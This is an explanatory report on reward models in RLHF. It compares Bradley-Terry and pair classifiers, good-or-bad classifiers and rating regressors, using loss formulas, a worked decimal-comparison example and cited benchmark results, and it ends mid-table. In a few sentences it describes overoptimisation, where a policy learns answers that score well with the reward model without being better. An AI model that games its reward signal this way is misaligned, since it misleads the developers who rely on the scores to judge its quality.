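# Classifiers, rating regressors and critique generators as reward models in RLHF

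## What a reward model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers collect a limited number of these judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores answers from the language model being trained, called the policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

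Ordinary machine learning needs a loss function, a formula that returns a lower number for a better output. RLHF uses a reward model because nobody has such a formula for helpfulness or tact. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes human preferences as the proxy that developers use instead. A reward model approximates those preferences, so it is two steps removed from quality itself. Much of the difference between good and bad reward models lies in what information about quality is lost in those two steps.

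### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an early and unusually clear example of the loop. The team started with a language model trained on human-written summaries and used it to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They trained a reward model on those choices. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote a summary, the reward model returned one number for the whole text, and the algorithm used that number to update the policy. The team could then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's output and repeat the process. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that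 had not been trained on human feedback.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the same loop from summaries to instructions of all kinds, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model was trained on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. This stage needs a reward model because the policy keeps writing new answers that no person has read, and each must be scored immediately. Textbooks still teach this loop, although InstructGPT itself has been superseded.

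It has a weak point. The reward model learns from answers that some earlier policy wrote, and training then pushes the policy away from them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the reward model must extrapolate further and further as this goes on. The policy can end up with answers that score well and are no better, or worse, which is the failure known as overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against it by subtracting a penalty from the score:

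R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability of the answer under the current policy, π, with its probability under the policy before reinforcement learning, π₀. The more probable an answer has become, the larger its penalty, which β scales. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model has seen and discourages it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

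Several algorithms can use the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both OpenAI teams used, limits how far each update can move the policy and uses a value network to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the need for a value network, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

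### Reading a judgment out of a language model

Nearly all reward models for text start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. Developers could in principle train a scorer from scratch, but it would first have to learn to interpret text.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the backbone computes a long list of numbers, layer by layer, and the last layer's list is the token's hidden state. In the usual left-to-right design, each hidden state depends on that token and everything before it, so the hidden state at the end of an answer can carry information about the prompt and the complete answer.

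To write text, the model also needs a language-modelling head, a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by the hidden state gives one number per token, called a logit. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text.

A scalar head is what remains if one shrinks that matrix to a single row. It multiplies the last hidden state, h, by one list of weights, w, and may add a constant, b:

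r = w · h + b

The reward model outputs one number for the whole answer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by removing the final layer that produces token logits and having the model output a scalar. Stiennon and colleagues added a linear head with random initial weights. Because the weights start out random, the number is meaningless until the model is trained, and what it means then depends on the training data.

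If the data are choices between answers, the head learns to score the preferred answer above the other, which makes the model a classifier reward model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, calls the version with a scalar head and pairwise training the most common kind. If the data are ratings, the head learns to predict the rating, which makes the model a regression reward model. The two can have the same architecture, but a regressor's head can also have several rows. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used five, one for each quality that its annotators had rated.

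A critique generator keeps the language-modelling head. It reads the prompt with one or more answers and writes an evaluation token by token, ending in a verdict such as a score or a statement that one answer is better. A program then extracts the verdict from the text. Each token of the critique becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can work through a sum, detect a mistake and use that in the verdict. A scalar head instead computes its score from a hidden state that the backbone produces in a single pass.

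### What people are asked to provide

The reward model receives human judgments as preference pairs, ratings or written justifications. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred and sometimes how strongly. A rating is a number given to a single answer. A justification is a sentence or paragraph explaining the person's judgment.

Most datasets hold only one or two of the three kinds of feedback (ratings, preferences and justifications), but NVIDIA released all three for the same answers. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then added preferences and justifications. Annotators could call either answer slightly better (strength 1), better (2) or much better (3), or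 declare both invalid. They could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences.

When the same pairs of answers have both kinds of label, the difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlates with the stated preference at 0.90, so the labels mostly carry the same information. Yet annotators still agreed on a winner in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because a five-step scale is too coarse to register every difference people notice. Ratings also show whether either answer is any good, which comparisons don't, since annotators can prefer one of two useless answers. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues derived preferences from the ratings, but those preferences gave lacklustre results when used to train classifiers.

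The preference labels are noisy. Agreement between annotators on the raw preferences, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.878 only after the team kept the three closest judgments for each pair, then dropped the pairs on which even those diverged widely and the 22% that averaged out to no preference. A reward model trained on the cleaned set therefore learns from cases where people more or less agree, though the policy will also have to respond in cases where they don't.

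Justifications vary a good deal in length depending on the instructions. They average 483 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference and 215 in the later HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), whose guidelines asked for one or two sentences. A keyword count in the later dataset linked about half of the justifications to correctness, about half to coherence and just under a third to verbosity. Counting keywords is crude, but it gives some idea of what a preference label leaves out. Two people may choose the same answer, one for its accuracy and the other for its brevity, and their labels will be identical.

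Classifiers and regressors each mostly train on their own kind of label, but critique generators vary. Some train on human justifications, while many train only on preference labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) expresses the latter case as the probability of the critique given the answers, multiplied by the probability of the verdict given the critique, and marks only the verdict as supervised. The critique can therefore be anything that leads to the right verdict, even if its reasons are bad.

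### Other ways of dividing the field

The division into classifiers, regressors and critique generators follows the comparison that Wang and colleagues ran on HelpSteer2-Preference. Recent surveys mostly divide reward models instead into discriminative ones, which return only a number, and generative ones, which produce text. Classifiers and regressors both count as discriminative under this scheme. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and Pan and colleagues use it, and *RRC* (2026) calls these two the mainstream types.

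The terms "regression" and "classification" can be confusing here because both are applied to discriminative reward models. *RRC* describes these models as having a regression-style architecture, meaning that the head outputs a real number. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes them as treating reward modelling as a classification task, meaning that they are trained on labels such as better and worse. Both descriptions are defensible, since a typical classifier reward model has both features. The names used below are based on the training labels.

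*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses a different set of three classes: scalar, generative and semi-scalar. Semi-scalar models write a critique and return a number, usually through two separate heads. Liu and colleagues classify these hybrids as generative models with scalar outputs. In this report, semi-scalar models count as critique generators because they write an evaluation before scoring.

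The models that Pan and colleagues call probability-based are the hardest to place. They keep the language-modelling head but may not write a critique, and the reward is the probability of a token such as "yes" in reply to a question about the answer. The survey groups them with the generative models because they keep that head. Their training labels and outputs are like a classifier's, so the ones that don't write a critique belong with the classifiers below.

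Reward models of all these types also differ in what they evaluate. A pointwise model evaluates one answer at a time, while a pairwise model compares two; critique generators can be either. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer, which matters mainly for mathematics and code.

### A running example

The following sections use an invented example in which a user asks a model whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In answer A, the model thanks the user for an interesting question, explains over several paragraphs how decimals work, and concludes that 9.11 is larger because 11 is larger than 9. Answer B is one line: "No, 9.9 is larger, since it equals 9.90."

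People prefer B to A, with a preference strength of 2 out of 3. On the helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they give A a 1 and B a 4. One of them explains that B is right, while A is friendly and thorough but gets the comparison backwards. A is longer and more polite, so correctness is B's only advantage. The example is deliberately easy so that any scoring error is obvious. A simple program could check this answer, and developers often use such checks instead of a reward model where they exist.

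A regressor that had learned its task perfectly would return 1 for A and 4 for B. A classifier might return −6 and −2, which is just as good for a classifier because only the gap between its scores has meaning. Best-of-n keeps B either way. GRPO also treats both sets of scores the same, because with a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for A and +1 for B in each case. The difference does affect PPO with a KL penalty, because the penalty is subtracted from the score in the same units, and a gap of 4 outweighs more of it than a gap of 3. A pairwise critique generator may correctly conclude that B is better, but it gives neither answer a score, so someone must decide how to turn the verdict into a reward before PPO or GRPO can use it.

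## Classifiers that learn which answer people prefer

Researchers use the word "classifier" for three designs that differ in what the model takes as input and what the loss compares.

A Bradley-Terry classifier scores one answer at a time and is trained on the difference between two answers' scores. A good-or-bad classifier also takes one answer at a time, but it is trained on answers individually labeled good or bad, and its logit serves as the reward. A pair classifier takes both answers together and outputs only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, without a critique.

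The usual reward model with a scalar head is the Bradley-Terry model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes fitting it as training a binary classifier with a logistic regression loss, which is why it is called a classifier.

### From a comparison to a loss

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a way of ranking competitors from paired contests. Each competitor i has a strength p, a positive number, and the chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

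P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so it helps to write each strength as p = e^r, where r is an unbounded score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In a reward model, the competitors are answers, and the scalar head computes r for each answer.

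Training looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Lambert points out that maximising the average log-probability is not the same as maximising the average probability. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the model gave the actual choice a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

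Suppose that, partway through training, a classifier scores the long wrong answer A at 1.2 and the short right answer B at 0.4. This could easily happen if longer answers had usually won in its training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias among the standard weaknesses of these models. People preferred B, and the classifier gives that choice a probability of σ(0.4 − 1.2) = σ(−0.8) = 0.31. The loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer a probability of 0.5.

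The slope of the loss equals one minus the probability of the actual choice, here 0.69, and it pushes B's score up and A's score down equally. At the earlier scores of −6 for A and −2 for B, the probability of B is 0.98 and the push has shrunk to 0.02. The push never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if a single annotator's choice is the only evidence for the gap. Lambert notes that developers most commonly make just one pass through the training data, to avoid overfitting.

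Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.2 and B 10.4. The difference is still −0.8, so the probability, the loss and the slope don't change. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies. Since the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, the added constant could also differ between prompts without changing the loss. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

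A single score is therefore not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a system that needs calibrated confidence, for instance to block unsafe answers, must add a layer that converts scores into probabilities. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a simpler remedy that fixes only the zero point. It adds a regularisation term based on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. In the example, that sum is 1.6 and its square is 2.56; after 10 is added to each score, the square is about 467. Penalising the square pulls the scores back towards zero, while the main loss still sets the gap between them.

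The same loss extends to rankings of more than two answers. One can split the ranking into all its pairs and average their losses. The InstructGPT team, for example, got 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers. Alternatively, the Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The top answer is chosen from the whole list with probability equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the list. The runner-up is then chosen from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on down the ranking. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

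### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss doesn't depend on how strongly people preferred the winner. Annotators preferred B with a strength of 2 out of 3, but the loss would have been 1.17 at any strength. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength, m, on HelpSteer2-Preference.

The margin loss, introduced in the Llama 2 paper, subtracts m from the gap before applying the logistic function. The scaled loss, devised by Wang and colleagues, multiplies the finished loss by m. The table gives both losses for the scores above and for a classifier that already orders the pair correctly.

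| Loss | Formula | A 1.2, B 0.4 | A −6, B −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 1.17 | 0.02 |
| Margin | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m) | 2.86 | 0.13 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 2.34 | 0.04 |

The two losses behave similarly when the classifier is wrong but differently once it is right. Under the margin loss, a gap of 4 counts as a gap of only 2, and training continues to widen it. This loss assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of the classifier's score, though there is no particular reason why it should. The fitted gap also includes the margin, so it no longer corresponds to how often people prefer one answer to the other.

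The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the pair to the model m times. A strong preference therefore affects training more, but the loss sets no minimum distance between the scores. The scaled version did best of the three on the benchmark Wang and colleagues used.

### What Bradley-Terry assumes about people

The Bradley-Terry formula came from contests between players, and it is not obvious why it should also describe how someone chooses between two paragraphs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the conditions under which it does.

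Their first assumption is that every answer to a given prompt has a fixed utility, r, the same for everyone. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, b, and always picks the answer with the higher total. So an annotator who sees answers 1 and 2 picks answer 1 whenever

r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂

Each annotator's choice is deterministic, and the randomness comes from not knowing which annotator will get the task. The second assumption is that the difference between the biases, b₂ − b₁, follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The probability that this difference is less than r₁ − r₂ is then σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

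A normal distribution would work nearly as well. It gives the model that the psychologist Thurstone proposed in 1927, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of σ. Sun and colleagues say people prefer the logistic curve because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry differently, as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models, but also adds assumptions about distributions.

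Under these assumptions, the gap between two answers' scores measures how much annotators agree on which is better. If 98% of annotators prefer B to A, the fitted gap is 3.9, whether B is enormously better or only slightly better in a way that nearly everyone notices. The gap therefore indicates the size of an improvement only to the extent that larger improvements produce more agreement. This is one reason for collecting preference strengths as well.

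Preference datasets also usually contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate strength for each answer. Each answer is usually compared with just one other, once, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate strengths grows as N log N. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, had enough comparisons to estimate a strength for each model. The data that Sun and colleagues cite included about 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model.

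Reward models avoid this problem because the head learns one function from hidden states to scores instead of a separate strength for each answer. Every comparison therefore provides evidence about all similar answers. Statisticians used the same approach in the 1970s to rate competitors from their characteristics. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network working from fixed features recovers the true differences in utility, provided the true utility is a reasonably smooth function of those features. Their error bound becomes loose for pairs with a near-certain winner, which suggests comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

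The single fixed utility is the most criticized assumption because it forces preferences to be transitive, meaning that if people prefer P to Q and Q to R, they must prefer P to R. A group can violate this even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, if one annotator ranks three answers P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q, then two out of three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because P's score would have to be higher than Q's, Q's higher than R's, and R's higher than P's. The best a Bradley-Terry classifier can do is give all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for each of these preferences when the real figure is 67%.

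*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the order of a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that if at least three labellers each rank n answers, and their rankings follow a standard model of random choice, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − e^−poly(n), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. This probability quickly approaches 1 as n grows.

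The theorem is sound, but how much it matters in practice is harder to judge. A single cycle among hundreds of answers satisfies it, and a cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if some other answer beats them all. Cycles are also less likely to matter for a question like the one about 9.11, where correctness dominates, than for a poem that one reader judges by its rhythm and another by its imagery. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) concedes that Bradley-Terry may not capture the complexity of human preference but defends it as a useful approximation.

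*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds two smaller objections. The model has no outcome for a tie, so developers drop tied pairs or force a choice. It also gives an answer the same score regardless of the alternative, although an adequate explanation may look better beside a bad one than beside an excellent one.

### Reading both answers at once

A pair classifier escapes the single score by never computing one. Dong and colleagues built theirs from Llama 3 8B, a language model with its language-modelling head left in place. The input contains the prompt, then the two answers under the headings "Response A" and "Response B", and the target is a single token, "A" or "B". (The letters refer to positions on the page here, and have nothing to do with answers A and B of the running example.) To use the trained model, one reads off the probabilities of the two tokens, p_A and p_B, and computes

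P(first answer preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the logits of the two tokens are Z_A and Z_B, the ratio above equals σ(Z_A − Z_B), so the training loss is −log σ of a difference, as in Bradley-Terry. But a Bradley-Terry classifier scores each answer separately, whereas here each logit depends on both answers, so the classifier can locate the point on which they disagree. In the running example, that point is whether 9.11 exceeds 9.9, and the rest of answer A is irrelevant.

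A pair classifier can represent cyclic preferences because an answer's logit can depend on which answer it is paired with. For example, it can give P a 67% chance of being preferred over Q, Q a 67% chance over R, and R a 67% chance over P.

A pair classifier does not give each answer its own reward. Finding the best of m answers with the pair classifier in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) takes a knockout tournament of m − 1 comparisons, which yields a winner but no scores. If the preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the answers are paired. A Bradley-Terry classifier automatically gives complementary probabilities when the answers swap places, but a pair classifier may give a higher probability to whichever answer comes first. Dong and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this bias.

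*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gets a score from the classifier by having a language model write a reference answer, running the classifier on the reference and the new answer in both orders, and averaging the probabilities that the new answer wins. If the classifier gives answer B an 80% chance of beating reference A when B comes first and a 70% chance when B comes second, B's score is 0.75. Averaging removes the effect of position, so A's score against B must be 0.25. But most answers will score near 0 against a strong reference and near 1 against a weak one, so comparisons are fair only among answers scored against the same reference.

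GRAM also changes the training. In an initial stage, the backbone learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. Next it learns to predict "A" or "B", with label smoothing: the target gives the correct token a probability of 1 − ε rather than 1, and gives the other token ε. Wang, Gan and colleagues show that the loss then becomes

loss = −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε · (Z_A − Z_B)

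when "A" is correct. This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge on the size of the gap. With their ε of 0.1 the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. Beyond that, more confidence costs more than it gains, so the endless widening of gaps under the ordinary loss stops.

Three teams have compared models that read each answer alone with models that read the answers together, using the same preference data for both versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the label. Each prompt in the RewardBench benchmark has a better and a worse answer, and the prompts are divided into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

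| Team and backbone | Test | Answers read alone | Answers read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T5 11B | Reddit summaries | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, chat | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out pairs from the training collection | 69.3 | 66.8 |
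| Wang, Gan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, average | 74.1 | 80.0 |

The results in the first three rows are from 2023 and 2024 and are now dated. Zhao and colleagues' single-answer model was a good-or-bad classifier, while the other single-answer models were Bradley-Terry. The large gain on reasoning makes sense if it helps to see where two solutions diverge. Getting that gain takes some training, since Llama 3 8B scored 73.5% on the same reasoning pairs when it was only prompted for its preference.

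In the GRAM comparison, reading answers one at a time worked better on pairs like those in training but worse on unfamiliar ones. This matters because a policy produces unfamiliar answers as it moves away from its starting point. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that mapping an answer straight to a number makes overfitting easy, while the noisier task of reading two answers and an instruction forces the model to learn something more general. Their experiments do not isolate the cause.

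The full GRAM method reached 85.1% on RewardBench. Label smoothing alone raised the plain pair classifier only from 80.0% to 80.7%, so the gain seems to depend mostly on learning to write answers first. That stage may also reduce the number of labels needed. After further training on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM was right on 75.6% of test pairs, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000.

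I would not read the GRAM figures as a general verdict on Bradley-Terry.

The Bradley-Terry baseline in that comparison was weak. Dong and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on other data, with a slightly older backbone of the same size, and it averages 84.7% across the four RewardBench categories. Their pair classifier averages 87.1%, a much smaller lead of 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2-Preference to output only which response was better, and it scored 90.0%, below the 91.5% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The benefit of reading answers together seems to vary with the data and the backbone, and it can disappear.

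A pair classifier can also write out its reasoning before the label, which makes it a critique generator. *GRAM-R²* (2025) adds this option to the GRAM design.

### Labelling each answer good or bad

The simplest classifier learns from individual answers rather than pairs. The preferred answer in each pair gets the label "good", the other gets "bad", and the model learns to predict each answer's label independently. If s is the logit for "good", the loss is −log σ(s) for a good answer and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a bad one.

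With logits of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, this classifier gives A a 77% chance of being good and B a 60% chance. The loss is 1.46 for A and 0.51 for B, for a total of 1.98. Adding 10 to both logits reduces the loss on B to almost zero but raises the loss on A to 11.2. So in a good-or-bad classifier, unlike a Bradley-Terry one, a logit of zero has a fixed meaning, which is that "good" and "bad" are equally likely.

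Xiao and Zhu give the hinge loss as an alternative, max(0, 1 − s·t), where s is the logit and t is 1 for a good text and −1 for a bad one. This loss is 2.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and it is zero once a logit is on the correct side by at least 1. Zhao and colleagues used a model that outputs the word "Good" or "Bad" instead of a scalar head, and took the probability of "Good" as the score.

What "good" means depends on where the label came from. In a preference pair, it means only that the answer beat its opponent. If both answers are excellent, one is still labeled "bad", and the same text could be "good" in one pair and "bad" in another. A classifier trained on these labels learns roughly how often a given kind of answer wins. If all answers to a prompt face the same pool of opponents, an answer with higher utility wins more often, so ranking by win rate still gives the same order as ranking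 by utility.

In mathematics, the label can mean something firmer. An outcome reward model, or outcome verifier, learns from solutions labelled 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Two wrong solutions both get 0, which no preference pair can express. As Lambert describes it, the design goes back to a 2021 project on grade-school maths problems, whose verifiers made a prediction after every token of a solution. The loss averages over the T tokens:

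loss = −(1/T) · Σ [ c · log p_t + (1 − c) · log(1 − p_t) ]

Here c is the label for the complete solution, and p_t is the probability, predicted at token t, that the final answer will be correct. Every token in a solution gets the same label, so a developer can combine the predictions into one score, for example by averaging them.

The labels are easy to collect when a program can check the final answer, but they reflect only whether that answer is correct. A reply that says 9.9 is larger than 9.11 "because it has fewer digits" gets a 1 at every token, including those that state the false rule. To address this, process reward models are trained on a label for each step of the reasoning. Lambert regards outcome reward models as a fairly niche area of the literature, with implementations that differ from paper to paper.

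### Testing plain classification against Bradley-Terry

Taking pairs apart seems to waste information, since the classifier never learns which answer competed with which. Sun and colleagues argue that it may not matter. Their starting point is that best-of-n needs only the right order. If a learned reward r̂ ranks every two answers as the true utility r does, so that

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) · (r₁ − r₂) > 0

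then it will select the same answer as r, however distorted its gaps are. They call this property order consistency. Bradley-Terry aims at something harder, the actual probability of each preference, and ordinary classification often succeeds without accurate probabilities.

If people prefer answer B to answer A, a classifier that labels B good and A bad orders them correctly. It can misorder them only if it mislabels at least one, and the chance of that is at most the sum of its chances of mislabeling each. Reducing errors on single answers therefore lowers an upper limit on ordering errors. Any standard classification method can do this, including methods that cannot train on differences between scores.

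The argument is limited because PPO with a KL penalty uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. The accompanying theorem links agreement with noisy annotators to agreement with true utility, but only when the model agrees with the annotators' labels more than 85% of the time. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 70% of new ones, so the theorem covers only fairly clean data.

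The experiments are therefore worth more attention than the theorem. Sun and colleagues generated answers with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. To simulate annotators, they used existing open-source reward models, called "golden" models, to assign each answer a utility. The simulated label for a pair was correct with probability σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the absolute difference in utility and β sets the annotators' skill. The simulated annotators therefore made more mistakes on close pairs, as people do.

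The team tested six values of β, which gave error rates from 5% to 38%, and four numbers of labelled pairs, from 5,000 to 40,000. They also tried three ways of choosing which answers to pair, and repeated everything with five random seeds. In each setting they compared three reward models: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network as a good-or-bad classifier, and a good-or-bad classifier made of decision trees, built with the LightGBM software. There were 12,960 runs in total. In each, the reward model picked the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the golden model measured how much better the picks were than the base model's ordinary output.

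The good-or-bad classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry. They did better at every quantity of labels when β was 1, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

That last result matters because annotators often disagree in practice and developers often clean their data before training. Bradley-Terry did worse overall even though the simulated annotators made errors according to a logistic curve, exactly as it assumes, which should have suited it. The advantage of plain classification must therefore come from how the models learn from limited, noisy data, not from a more realistic model of human judgment. The runs did not test how either method handles intransitive annotators or prompts on which people disagree more than usual.

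The labels were also more useful when the two answers came from different prompts, especially when the answers to any one prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts differ more in utility on average, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes. A golden model can make such comparisons easily because it gives every answer a number. Experiments with simulated annotators can't show whether people can sensibly judge an explanation of decimals to be better than a reply about a holiday booking.

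The main reason for caution is that the reward models were small. To make so many runs practical, Sun and colleagues computed the features of every answer once, with Gemma 2B, and kept them fixed. Each reward model was a three-layer network or a set of decision trees trained on those features, and a run took less than half an hour on one processor core. In ordinary RLHF, training adjusts the whole backbone, so the loss also shapes the features. A Bradley-Terry loss might train a backbone to represent the differences between two answers to the same prompt better than separate labels would, or it might overfit sooner. The experiments don't test either possibility, and they evaluate the reward only with best-of-500 sampling.

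## Regressors that predict the rating a person would give

A regression reward model is trained on the ratings people give to single answers, and it predicts the rating a person would give a new one. The scale usually has five or ten points, according to Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Once trained, a regressor can do the same job as a Bradley-Terry classifier, since both take an answer and output one score, but only the regressor's score has to match a person's rating.

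### Training on squared error

The architecture is the familiar linear layer on the hidden state of the answer's last token. For each answer, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction, r, and the human rating, y:

loss = (r − y)²

Suppose that, partway through training, a regressor predicts 2.6 for the long wrong answer A and 2.9 for the short right answer B. B is ahead, so best-of-n would already keep the right one. But people rated the answers 1 and 4, and the mean squared error is

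[(2.6 − 1)² + (2.9 − 4)²] / 2 = (2.56 + 1.21) / 2 = 1.89

Both predictions are close to 2.87, the average helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2. This regressor has learned little beyond that average, and the loss shows this even though the predictions are in the right order.

A Bradley-Terry classifier with the same two scores would have a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.69 if there were no gap, so it would also have a good deal left to learn. But its loss pushes the two scores apart with equal force and never quite stops, whereas squared error pushes each prediction in proportion to its own error. A's prediction therefore moves down faster than B's moves up, and both stop when they reach 1 and 4. If the scores were 11 and 14, the gap would be the correct 3 points and the Bradley-Terry loss would be only 0.05, but the mean squared error would be 100. Wang and colleagues can compare a regressor's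 scores across prompts because squared error fixes the level of the scores as well as the gap.

When several people rate the same answer, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of their ratings. For ratings of 0, 4 and 4, this is about 2.67, a rating nobody gave. Minimising squared error is equivalent to assuming that ratings are normally distributed around the true value with constant variance, much as Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for differences in taste.

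Rating regression also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The HelpSteer2 guidelines define 4 as extremely helpful, 3 as mostly helpful and 0 as not helpful at all, but the step from 0 to 1 may not mean as much to an annotator as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression drops this assumption by learning the thresholds that separate the categories on a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies ordinal regression to graded preferences, where it replaces the fixed margins and multipliers that developers otherwise choose by hand.

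### Combining several ratings into one reward

The HelpSteer2 regressor's loss includes its predictions for all five rated attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgment, correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. For the other two attributes, neither end of the scale is better. Complexity ranges from language a child could follow to the language of an expert, and verbosity ranges from succinct to wordy.

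An example in the guidelines shows how a response can score high on some attributes and low on others. The prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

Separate ratings were meant to keep length from being mistaken for helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *HelpSteer*, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, that preference data don't specify why an answer is better, so a model can pick up accidental patterns such as favoring long answers that don't help. A regressor with a verbosity output can represent length separately from helpfulness.

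Reinforcement learning needs a single number, which is usually a weighted sum of the outputs. When Wang and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, they used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. They used only the first three as the reward for training policies. The table applies both versions to invented ratings for A, B and a new answer C, which reaches the right conclusion after several paragraphs of explanation.

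| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward, five weights | Reward, three weights |
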